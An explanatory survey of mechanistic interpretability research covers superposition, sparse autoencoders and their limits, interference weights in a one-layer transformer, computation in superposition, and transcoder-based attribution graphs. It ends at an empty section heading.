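# Interpretability Programs That Do Not Start From Enumerating Features

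## Superposition and the usual first step of listing features

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out the computation inside it. People design the training process, but training sets the numbers the network computes with, and nobody decides or records what those numbers mean. Most researchers start by listing the individual properties a network represents ("this text is in French", "this sentence mentions a dog") and then ask how the network combines them. The list is hard to obtain and hard to trust, largely because of superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has dimensions. Some research programs therefore start from something other than the list, though it is not clear in advance whether this avoids the problem of superposition or only postpones it.

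### Activations, weights and directions

A network's weights, also called its parameters, are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same for every input. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at some point while processing a particular input. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a research post by the interpretability company Goodfire, compares the weights to a program's source code and the activations to its variables while it runs.

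Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information between positions. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. They multiply the vector by a matrix, apply a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiply by a second matrix. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The numbers between the two matrix multiplications are the layer's neurons.

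Some neurons respond to only one thing, but most neurons in language models do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

The usual response is to study directions in activation space instead of single neurons. A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the network represents, and researchers usually assume that it corresponds to a direction. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". In this view, an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly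 its feature is present. Researchers read a feature back by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction.

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the study from the AI company Anthropic that framed this subject, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that networks use this room to represent more features than they have dimensions. This is called superposition. Because the features' directions are not exactly at right angles, they overlap, and the presence of one feature disturbs the reading of another, an effect called interference.

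Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, but a polysemantic neuron is weak evidence of superposition because neurons can be polysemantic without it. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that rotating a set of orthogonal features out of alignment with the neurons makes every neuron respond to several of them.

### Three features in a plane

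The smallest interesting case has three features and two dimensions. Each feature is represented by an arrow of length one from the origin, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any arrow with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −1/2. Each feature is either on (value 1) or off (value 0), and the activation is the sum of the arrows whose features are on.

| Features on | Readouts (dot products) | After a ReLU |
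|---|---|---|
| first only | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| first and second | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| all three | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is on, the raw readouts for the two absent features are wrong, but the errors are negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero and recovery is perfect. When two are on, each lowers the other's readout by a half, which a ReLU cannot correct. When all three are on, the arrows cancel and the activation is the same as for an empty input.

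How much features in superposition interfere depends on how often they are active together. If three features are each active independently on 1% of inputs, then about 1% of the inputs that activate any of them activate more than one. If each is active on half of inputs, that share rises to 57%. Superposition therefore works better when features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from most inputs. Most tokens have nothing to do with any given person, language or file format, so a network can pack the corresponding features tightly and they will rarely interfere.

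Elhage and colleagues showed that training produces such arrangements on its own. They trained small networks to compress a vector of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it, with a ReLU at the output. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, what the network stored depended on how sparse the features were. When features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of vectors pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their vectors arranged in a pentagon.

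Their analysis also explains why the ReLU is essential. For a purely linear network the loss behaves like a sum of two costs,

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wⱼ · wᵢ)²,

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and Iᵢ its importance. The left-hand sum penalises features that the network fails to represent, and the right-hand sum penalises overlap. Take the triangle with all importances equal to 1. Nothing goes unrepresented, but six ordered pairs each contribute 1/4, for a total of 1.5. Storing two features at right angles and dropping the third costs only 1. Shortening the triangle's arrows brings its cost down to 1 at best, so a linear network gains nothing from superposition. Add the ReLU and consider inputs with one feature on: the overlaps of −1/2 now cost nothing, and the triangle's total is zero.

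The same gap appears at scale. In the theoretical results that Shi and colleagues survey, a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a layer whose width grows almost with the square of the number of features active at once. Methods that search for a sparse explanation can work with a width proportional to that number, up to a logarithmic factor. A simple dot product may therefore fail to recover features that are recoverable in principle.

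### Getting the list with a sparse autoencoder

Elhage and colleagues wanted grounds for saying that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive. They thought the most promising tool would be the ability to go through all of the model's features, because a complete list would show which features are absent. They therefore called any method that produces such a list a "solution to superposition". They saw three routes: build models without superposition, find the overlapping directions in an ordinary model after training, or change the model somewhat to make them easier to find.

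Bricken and colleagues tried to build models without superposition but abandoned the approach. They forced activations to be sparse, in the extreme case letting only one neuron fire at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. To see why, suppose four equally common and mutually exclusive features each predict a different next token, and the network has one neuron that either fires or does not. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for either of two features, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

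That left the search for directions after the fact, and the standard tool for it is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE approximates each activation x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where b is a constant vector, the dᵢ are the directions in a learned dictionary, and fᵢ(x) says how strongly entry i is active. An encoder, which is one matrix multiplication followed by a ReLU, computes the fᵢ. Training rewards accurate rebuilding of x and penalises activity, so that only a few entries are active on any input. Each entry is a latent, and the hope is that it corresponds to a feature. People, or other language models, then read the passages on which a latent fires and write a description of it.

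Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Their results, which prompted a large research effort, included latents for Arabic script, mathematical prose, and base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. They also compared two transformers trained from different random starting points. The median correlation between a latent and its best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Latents that were purely artefacts of the method would probably not correlate this strongly, though this was an easy test because the two models had the same design and training data.

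### Why researchers distrust the list

An SAE's reconstruction of an activation is always incomplete. In an early measurement, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that replacing the activations at one layer of the small model Pythia-70M with an SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. This is a large loss, since a perplexity of 40 means that predictions are roughly as uncertain as a choice among 40 equally likely next tokens.

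The features on the list also depend on the size of the dictionary. In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace one broad latent as the dictionary grows. With 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found a single latent for base64. With 4,096 they found three: one responded more strongly to letters, one to digits, and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text. With 16,384 they found many more. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features" and that smaller dictionaries summarize that set.

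Later evidence counts against that conjecture. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved latents between SAEs of different sizes, including eight trained on GPT-2 Small with between 768 and 98,304 latents. Some latents from a larger SAE improved a smaller one's reconstruction, so the smaller list had been incomplete. Others duplicated information the smaller SAE already captured, sometimes by combining several of its latents into one. The sparsity penalty encourages this. A dictionary with three colours and three shapes must activate two latents to describe a blue square, whereas a dictionary with all nine combinations needs only one, which makes it sparser but no more fundamental. When Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first, a latent for "Einstein" split into latents such as "scientist",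 "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and should depend on the task.

Splitting can also remove the concept a researcher was looking for. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for question marks, periods and commas. The dictionary then no longer contains the general concept, though the model may well use it. We can infer little about the network from this absence. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies, regardless of what the network does with them.

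According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), many individual latents also rarely reappear when training is rerun with a different random seed. But the stable latents carry most of the signal that matters for reconstruction and prediction, and the unstable ones fall within regions of activation space that do recur. These regions may therefore be properties of the model even if the particular directions within them are not.

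The most worrying result comes from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which tested four SAE designs on artificial activations generated from known features. Three of the designs accounted for 71% of the variance while recovering only 7–9% of the features. On activations from real language models, SAEs with deliberately frozen parts matched fully trained ones on reconstruction, interpretability and the standard probing and editing tests. The artificial features were independent of each other, unlike real ones, but correlation seems unlikely to make recovery easier. Good scores on the usual tests are therefore poor evidence that a list of features is right.

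The underlying problem is that researchers have no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first, any function of the input, includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second, any property that humans can understand, excludes whatever a network discovers that people have not. They preferred the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but admitted that it is slightly circular. Researchers cannot use any of these definitions, or the training objective, to tell when a list of features is complete. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet first released in 2024, acknowledges that the objective, reconstruction plus sparsity, is only a proxy for interpretability. Even a perfect list would not show how the features act on each other, because overlap also corrupts the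 connections between them, a problem that Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider central in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

### Four other starting points

Transcoders are a borderline case because they start from a layer's input-output map but still learn a dictionary. Researchers train a wide substitute that turns an MLP layer's input into its output with only a few units active at a time, then trace computation through those units. This trains the substitute to reproduce what the layer computes, not merely what its activations contain. However, researchers still have to pick the dictionary's size, and Goodfire objects that all such methods treat the weights inside each layer as a black box.

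Parameter decomposition starts from a network's weights. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) call this a "parameters-first" approach, in contrast to the "activations-first" approach of SAEs. They split the weights into components that add up to the original network, chosen so that only a few are needed for any one input.

In a third program, researchers start from a named concept, such as honesty or harmfulness. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, contrast this with reverse engineering, in which researchers take a network apart and then try to work out what each part is for. Researchers who start from a concept look for the direction in the activations that represents it, and they don't need a complete list of features. But Elhage and colleagues warned that superposition can make even this simple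 method misleading, because unrelated features may overlap with the chosen direction and produce a signal along it.

The last program starts from a claim to prove, for example that a network answers at least a given share of inputs correctly. An explanation of the weights is useful if it yields a valid proof that takes less computation than checking every input.

The same questions apply to each program. What is its unit of explanation? Does an optimiser or a person choose the units, and would a different choice have worked as well? Where does interference reappear, if not in a list of features? How can anyone check that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes the computation the model itself performs? Matching the model's outputs is not enough, because different weights can produce the same behaviour.

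The answers determine whether a program removes, eases, or relocates the obstacle of superposition. It removes the obstacle if its explanation holds up without anyone having to tell overlapping directions apart, and the faithfulness check leaves nothing important unexplained. It eases the obstacle if the overlap remains but does less harm, or its harm becomes measurable. It relocates the obstacle if its units appear free of interference but interference of similar size returns elsewhere: in the connections between units, in an error term, in the examples used to define a concept, or in a remainder that a proof has to bound. The ReLU in the triangle eases the obstacle because it corrects every reading when one feature is on, though it doesn't correct the halved readings when two are on.

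## Why the weights stay hard to read even with a good list of features

Even a complete and correct list of features would not explain how the network uses them. The weights are the natural place to look, but when features share dimensions, the connections between them can't all be set independently, and many of those that appear when researchers write them out do nothing useful.

### Computing more functions than there are neurons

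A layer stores a feature if later layers can recover it, and the layer computes when it produces a new feature from existing ones, such as "French text that mentions a dog" from "French text" and "mentions a dog". Computation in superposition means that a layer computes more new features in this way than it has neurons.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how a layer could compute the logical AND of pairs of features with fewer neurons than pairs. If inputs are either 0 or 1, a single neuron can compute an AND exactly, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. But with one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would require 499,500 neurons. In the paper's construction, each neuron instead reads a random subset of the features with weight 1 and has a constant of −1 added to its input, so it stays at zero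 unless at least two features in its subset are on. Averaging the outputs of all the neurons that read both feature A and feature B then shows whether both are on.

For example, suppose each of 10,000 neurons reads any given feature with probability 0.1. About 100 of them read both A and B. If only A and B are on, all 100 output 1 and their average is 1. If only A and some other feature C are on, about ten of the 100 also read C and output 1, so the average is 0.1 when it should be 0. That error is tolerable, but if ten features are on, including A but not B, each of the nine others adds about 0.1 and the average reaches 0.9, which is hard to tell from a real AND. The construction therefore needs sparsity, so Hänni and colleagues assume that the number of active features stays below a fixed limit while the total number of features, m, grows.

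Under that assumption, if every input feature has its own dimension, the number of neurons needed for a given accuracy grows only as a power of log m, even though the number of pairs grows as m². If the inputs are already in superposition, the width has to grow roughly as √m. For many layers in a row, it has to grow roughly as m^(2/3), with extra layers in between to correct errors that could otherwise grow exponentially.

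Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights represents the AND of every pair of input features. Finding that a layer represents "French text that mentions a dog" is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that combination.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, found an upper limit on computation: n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n functions, although they can store a number of features that is exponential in n. The limit arises because a network design that can implement any chosen set of functions needs enough parameters to record which set was chosen. It applies when inputs and outputs are both in superposition. Layers that give every AND its own readout can exceed the limit, but only because the neuron count leaves out the readouts' parameters.

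The width needed to store features at a given sparsity is also known quite precisely for one simple case. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how wide a vector must be for every pairwise AND to be readable from it, when k of m features are active and the features have random directions. If k is much smaller than m, the required width is between 2k log m and 16k log m, depending on how one sets the readout thresholds and counts errors. Each AND has its own readout unit here too, so the result doesn't show that a layer can compute more functions than it has neurons.

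Real networks compute more than single ANDs. *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) described how to pack many small networks into one large one, but its error calculation for networks with several layers was wrong. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) corrects the error by packing the networks differently. If the large network has D neurons per layer, each small network has d, and at most z small networks are active at once, then about D²/(z²d²) small networks fit, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling D roughly quadruples the number that fit, while doubling z cuts it to about a quarter.

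The largest error in this construction comes from small networks that are switched off. Their activations are zero, but their weights are still part of the large network, so signals from the active networks leak into them and come back as noise one layer later. The construction works only if inactive networks can absorb some noise without switching on. *Rotations in Superposition* tested the corrected framework with hand-coded weights, and it worked when the small networks together had fewer than 0.4% as many weights as the large one. At that density, superposition occurs only when the large network is more than 250 times as wide as each small one, so networks that run on a laptop had little room for it.

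### Does training find these solutions?

There is less evidence from trained networks, and one result has already misled people. Braun and colleagues, who introduced parameter decomposition, trained a toy network that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced its good performance to an accident of the design, which mixed a little of each input into the targets for the others. Without the mixing, the network did no better on sparse inputs than one that computes 50 functions perfectly and ignores the other 50.

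Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, also removed the mixing, but trained the network on the fourth power of its errors, which penalizes a few large errors more heavily than the usual square does. The network then computed all 100 functions about equally well. Computing only half of them would have given a loss about 28 times higher. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features, much as in the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues. With the usual squared error, the same network still computed only half the functions. Training can therefore produce computation in superposition, but whether it does depends on the loss, and these toy networks don't show how much of it language models do.

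### Virtual weights

To get past polysemantic neurons, researchers look at the connections between features. In a transformer, one unit writes to the residual stream along some direction and a later unit reads from the stream along another. The dot product of the two directions is the virtual weight between the units. It gives the direct effect of the first unit on the second. For all pairs at once,

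V = R W,

where W has one column for each unit that writes (its decoder direction) and R has one row for each unit that reads (its encoder direction).

Suppose a network has to copy each of the three features from the previous section, represented as arrows in a plane, to its own output. Ideally, each feature would have a connection of 1 to its own output and 0 to the others. But the virtual weights are the arrows' dot products, so six of the nine are −1/2 instead of 0, only because three features share two dimensions.

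In larger models, some accidental weights will be large. In a stream with 256 dimensions, two random directions of length one typically have a dot product of about 0.06. But a unit connected to 4,096 others will have a virtual weight above 0.2 to at least one of them by chance alone. Sorting the connections by size brings these accidental weights to the top. Trained directions aren't random, but training creates little pressure to remove an overlap between two features that never matter at the same time.

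Researchers call these accidental connections interference weights. Olah and colleagues considered two ways to define them. The first compares the virtual weights with those the model would have if every connection could be trained separately, without the narrow stream. The second removes one weight and measures how the loss changes, and the weight counts as interference if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

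They tested these ideas on toy models whose intended connections they knew. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, they trained two models from different random starting points. The real weights were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. The two kinds could almost be separated by size. But when they put 128 features into 16 dimensions and gave the network a more complicated function to compute, the real and interference weights overlapped in size. They believe the same overlap affects Bricken and colleagues' base64 latent, but they had no known answer to compare with in that case.

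### A one-layer transformer written out in full

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) looks for interference weights in a real language model small enough to examine exhaustively. Anthropic's interpretability team trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters on English text and code. The model has no normalization layers, so each path through it is a fixed product of matrices. The team replaced the polysemantic neurons in the model's MLP layer with the 4,096 features of a transcoder trained to imitate that layer.

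They then wrote out every virtual weight. The inputs are 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, and the outputs are 4,096 logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next token.

| Connection | Number of virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Token or position → logit | 21.0 million |
| Token or position → transcoder feature | 21.0 million |
| Transcoder feature → logit | 16.8 million |
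| Token or position → logit, through four attention heads | 83.9 million |
| Token or position → transcoder feature, through four attention heads | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions, setting how strongly one attends to the other | 104.9 million |
| All | 331.4 million |

This is more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. The extra numbers aren't independent. About 2 million parameters determine all 21 million direct connections from inputs to logits, so changing one connection also changes others.

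For example, the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN" in the word ACETYLCHOLINE, but the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. The other paths also give their highest scores to odd tokens, "ely" on the attention path and "ATION" on the MLP path. The model predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that scores fairly well on every path.

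This is the clearest evidence in the study, because a bad dictionary can't explain it. Tokens and logits have known meanings, and no one had to extract them from superposition. The strange connection comes from squeezing 4,096 tokens through 256 dimensions.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measured each weight in two ways. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. It estimates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the predictions with and without the weight. For a weight w from a unit with activation s to the logit of token j, the estimate is

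effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)],

where pⱼ is the probability the model gives to token j and E is an average over the training text. The formula shows how a large weight can have almost no effect. If w and s are both 1 and the model gives token j a probability of one half, the result is 0.125. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, the result is about 0.00005. A weight that promotes a token the other paths have already ruled out hardly changes anything.

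Helpfulness is the average change in the loss when the weight is removed, so it is positive for weights that improve predictions. For the same kind of weight,

helpfulness = E[ln(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw · 1(j is the correct token)].

When w is positive, the logarithm is negative, which means that removing the weight moves probability from token j to the alternatives. The second term favours keeping the weight only when j is the correct token. Since "utions" is never correct after "IN", its weight can only make predictions on the training data worse.

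Effectiveness takes little enough compute to estimate for all 331 million weights. Helpfulness is a better test of whether a weight is interference, but it takes a lot of compute to estimate for connections that don't lead directly to a logit. Most weights also help on some tokens and hurt on others, so estimating whether the weights in a sample help or hurt on average required a billion tokens.

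Sorting the direct weights from "IN" by effectiveness gives a much more sensible list. "T" comes first, "E" second, and the other leading tokens are plausible capitalized endings. The weight to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the best ones. For a feature that responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, the largest raw weights point to Arabic-script tokens. Sorting moves those down the list but still leaves other harmful weights mixed in with helpful ones. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest raw weights are already sensible and sorting makes little difference.

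Large weights can also be misleading when their effects cancel out. For example, one feature responds to line breaks in code, but its largest positive direct inputs come from positions in the text. These almost exactly cancel other position inputs that arrive through attention. The important connections are negative ones from spaces and similar tokens, which stop the feature from firing on those tokens. Sorting connections by effectiveness put these negative ones at the top.

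In a sample of 1,111 weights from all the types of connection, the most effective weights were all helpful. The most effective helpful weight of each type was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. In a larger sample of 7,765, the harmful weights together did about 8% as much harm as the helpful ones did good. Interference therefore does the model fairly little harm, though it can badly mislead someone reading the weights.

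### Too many helpful weights

If most of the 331 million weights were interference, deleting them might leave a circuit small enough to read. Turner and colleagues deleted weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. Removing 70% of the weights raised the loss by 0.01 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Removing 85% raised it by about 0.07, which they round up to 0.1. These increases are small, since the whole model improves on uniform guessing by about 4.9 nats. Deleting weights by raw size gave much worse results. But when they kept only 1% of the weights, about as many as the original model has parameters, performance suffered badly.

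The sample suggests that a better way of choosing weights wouldn't solve the problem. About 48% of the weights had positive average helpfulness. Counting only the weights whose helpfulness was clearly above zero still leaves tens of millions, many more than the original 2.9 million parameters.

A less strict standard leaves fewer weights to read. About 2.4% of the weights, or 8 million, account for 90% of the total helpfulness in the sample, and 13.6%, or 45 million, account for 99%. These totals add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together may do more damage than the sum. Even 8 million connections is a lot to read for a model with one layer.

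Turner and colleagues think the weights are hard to read because they connect the wrong units. The same computation can need many connections between one set of units and few between another. Suppose 2,000 tokens end words and 2,000 others begin them. Linking every ending token to every beginning token takes 4 million connections, while linking the two groups takes only one. Some shorter description must exist, because the original parameters and the transcoder's, about 5 million numbers in all, determine every virtual weight. But a short description can still be unreadable, as the original parameters are. The study doesn't find better units, and its transcoder still contains some polysemantic features, so it is still a conjecture that there are units that need few connections and are easy to understand.

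### What this means for reading circuits from weights

Researchers who want to read circuits from weights need a way to tell which connections matter, and they need units with only a few such connections between them. A list of features provides neither. Olah and colleagues say that Anthropic turned to attribution graphs, which trace computation on one prompt at a time, mainly to avoid interference weights. Each graph leaves out connections between features that aren't active on its prompt, but it explains only that prompt.

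Splitting the weights into parameter components doesn't automatically avoid interference either. The components also pass information to each other through the residual stream, and Turner and colleagues expect similar interference in the connections between them. A proof about the model's behaviour has to bound the effect of every weight, including the useless ones.

Large dictionaries make all of this harder. Olah and colleagues mention dictionaries with tens of millions of features and worry that they will need billions. Ten million features form about 100 trillion ordered pairs, too many to remove each connection one by one. Some measures take less compute, such as weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together. In the one-layer model, a measure of this kind gave results close to effectiveness.

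All these measures also depend on the text used to compute them, and a weight that does nothing on ordinary text could still matter on an input chosen to exploit it. Olah and colleagues think that alignment researchers can probably ignore interference weights, but they aren't fully convinced. Interference weights are real connections, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail.

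## Tracing computation through transcoders

MLP layers make it hard to follow a computation from one latent to the next. Researchers can train one SAE on the activations before a layer and another on those after it, but a latent usually corresponds to a mixture of very many neurons, each of which applies its own nonlinear function. An early latent's effect on a later one therefore depends on everything else in the input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a latent for Polish surnames that activates a later latent in one sentence. An experiment on that sentence doesn't show whether Polish surnames always have this effect, or whether English surnames would have it too. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the whole layer with a substitute whose parts are easier to follow.

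### What a transcoder learns

A transcoder takes the vector x that enters an MLP layer and tries to produce the vector MLP(x) that leaves it. It is itself an MLP with one hidden layer, but it is much wider than the original and only a few of its units are active at a time:

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one latent (the papers on transcoders call latents features). Row i of W_enc is the direction that latent i reads, called its encoder direction. Column i of W_dec is the direction it writes, called its decoder direction. Training minimises

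‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ(x).

As in an SAE, the second term keeps most latents inactive, and the constant λ sets how much accuracy training gives up for sparsity.

An SAE has almost the same formula, but it is trained to reconstruct its own input. Suppose a layer receives three features that are each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when the first two are both on, regardless of the third. An SAE on the layer's input has to represent all three features, including the one the layer doesn't use. An SAE on the output needs only one latent, but that latent doesn't show how the layer computed the result. A transcoder also needs only one latent, which reads the first two features, adds a constant of −1 and writes the result. Its encoder direction shows which features the layer used, and its decoder direction shows what the layer produced.

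The connections between latents in different layers also become simple. If an earlier latent has activation aₛ and decoder direction dₛ, and a later one has encoder direction eₜ, the first directly contributes its activation times the virtual weight between them,

aₛ (dₛ · eₜ),

leaving normalisation aside. The virtual weight is the same for every prompt, and only aₛ changes. SAE latents on either side of an ordinary MLP layer have no such fixed weight between them.

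Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on three language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They put each transcoder in place of its MLP layer and measured the model's prediction loss on 3.2 million tokens. At a given level of sparsity, the transcoders did at least as well as SAEs trained on the layer's output. But they had tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

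They also tried to interpret 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's latents and 38 of the SAE's. That difference is too small to rank the methods, but 16 of the 38 SAE latents seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the 41 transcoder latents.

A better test of the connections is to work out what a latent does from them alone. Dunefsky and colleagues tried this on random latents in GPT-2 Small, without reading any text that activated them. One latent received its input from earlier latents whose fixed connections to the vocabulary were strongest for semicolons, opening brackets, surnames and years such as 1973. The researchers guessed that it responded to semicolons in citations like "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". When they then read the text that activated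 it, they found that exact citation.

Their largest case study concerned prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which GPT-2 Small tends to complete with a number above 37. They built all 100 prompts of this form and studied one late MLP layer that earlier work had identified as important. Keeping only 23 or fewer transcoder latents preserved the behaviour better than keeping the same number of neurons. The most active latents responded to years in a certain range and promoted the years after it. But adding the 24th latent, which promoted all years equally, sharply reduced performance, and even the full transcoder did not match the original layer.

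### Writing to several layers

With one transcoder per layer, the same piece of information often appears as a long chain of near-identical latents. One likely reason is that in many models the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer. Later layers normalise the stream before reading it, so anything written early shrinks relative to the rest unless the model keeps writing it. Each transcoder then needs its own latent for the repeated write.

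In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent still reads from the residual stream at one layer but writes to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, approximate the MLP output at layer ℓ as

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k,

where a^k contains the activations of the latents that read at layer k. Training adds up the reconstruction errors of all layers, so a single early latent can account for a signal that the model repeats many times.

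For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with latents in the first layer. The average path length from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Shorter paths are easier to read, and one missing latent is less likely to break them. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph can't show. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer transcoder leaves out part of the real computation.

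Cross-layer transcoders are also large. In a model with 17 MLP layers, a latent needs nine decoder directions on average instead of one. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million latents for a 2-billion-parameter model would take about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. They estimate about 3,800 hours for one with 5 million latents for a 9-billion-parameter model. The largest they trained had 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. On average, 88 latents per token were active in the research model and 235 in Haiku.

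### From a prompt to a graph

Substituting transcoders for all the MLP layers produces a replacement model. It is a rough copy of the original because each layer's errors feed into the next. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, since Ameisen and colleagues left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence.

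To explain a model's output on a particular prompt, researchers run the original model on that prompt and record the difference between each MLP layer's output and its transcoder's. They add these differences, called error terms, as constants to the replacement model, which uses transcoders in place of the MLP layers. The replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This would happen however bad the transcoders were, so the match isn't evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way.

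They then also freeze the attention pattern and the normalisation divisors at their values on the prompt. The attention pattern determines how much each position draws on each earlier one, and the divisors rescale the residual stream.

Freezing the attention weights and normalisation factors makes everything between the latents linear. A frozen attention head multiplies the vectors at earlier positions by a fixed matrix and fixed attention weights, then adds the results. Frozen normalisation divides by a fixed number. The transcoder latents and constant error terms replace the MLP layers, which would otherwise be the remaining nonlinearity. The only nonlinear step left is inside each latent, where its total input determines its activation.

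An edge from source s to target t in the attribution graph is

A_{s→t} = aₛ w_{s→t}, with w_{s→t} = eₜ · (J dₛ),

where J is the matrix that carries a vector from the source's layer and position to the target's, along every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. A cross-layer latent has one such term for each layer it writes to before the target. Input tokens and error terms are also sources, and the logits of likely next tokens are also targets. The edges into a latent, together with any constant in its encoder, add up exactly to its input.

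For example, suppose a latent C has a constant of −1 and receives two edges. Latent A is at the same token position, with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to C, so its edge is 4 × 0.5 = 2. Latent B is at an earlier position and has an activation of 3. An attention head gives that position a weight of 0.4. The head's matrix maps B's decoder direction to a vector whose dot product with C's encoder direction is 2. The linear weight from B to C is therefore 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and B's edge is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. C's input is 2 + 2.4 − 1 = 3.4, and halving B's activation would lower it to 2.2.

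That prediction holds only if the attention weight stays at 0.4. If halving B also reduced the head's attention to B's position, say to a weight of 0.1, B would contribute only 0.3 and C's input would be 1.3. The graph doesn't show such effects, which matter a great deal for some prompts. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows a connection from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but it leaves out the interesting part of the computation, which is that the model attended to that "Sally" because "Aunt" came just before it.

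### Pruning, grouping and testing

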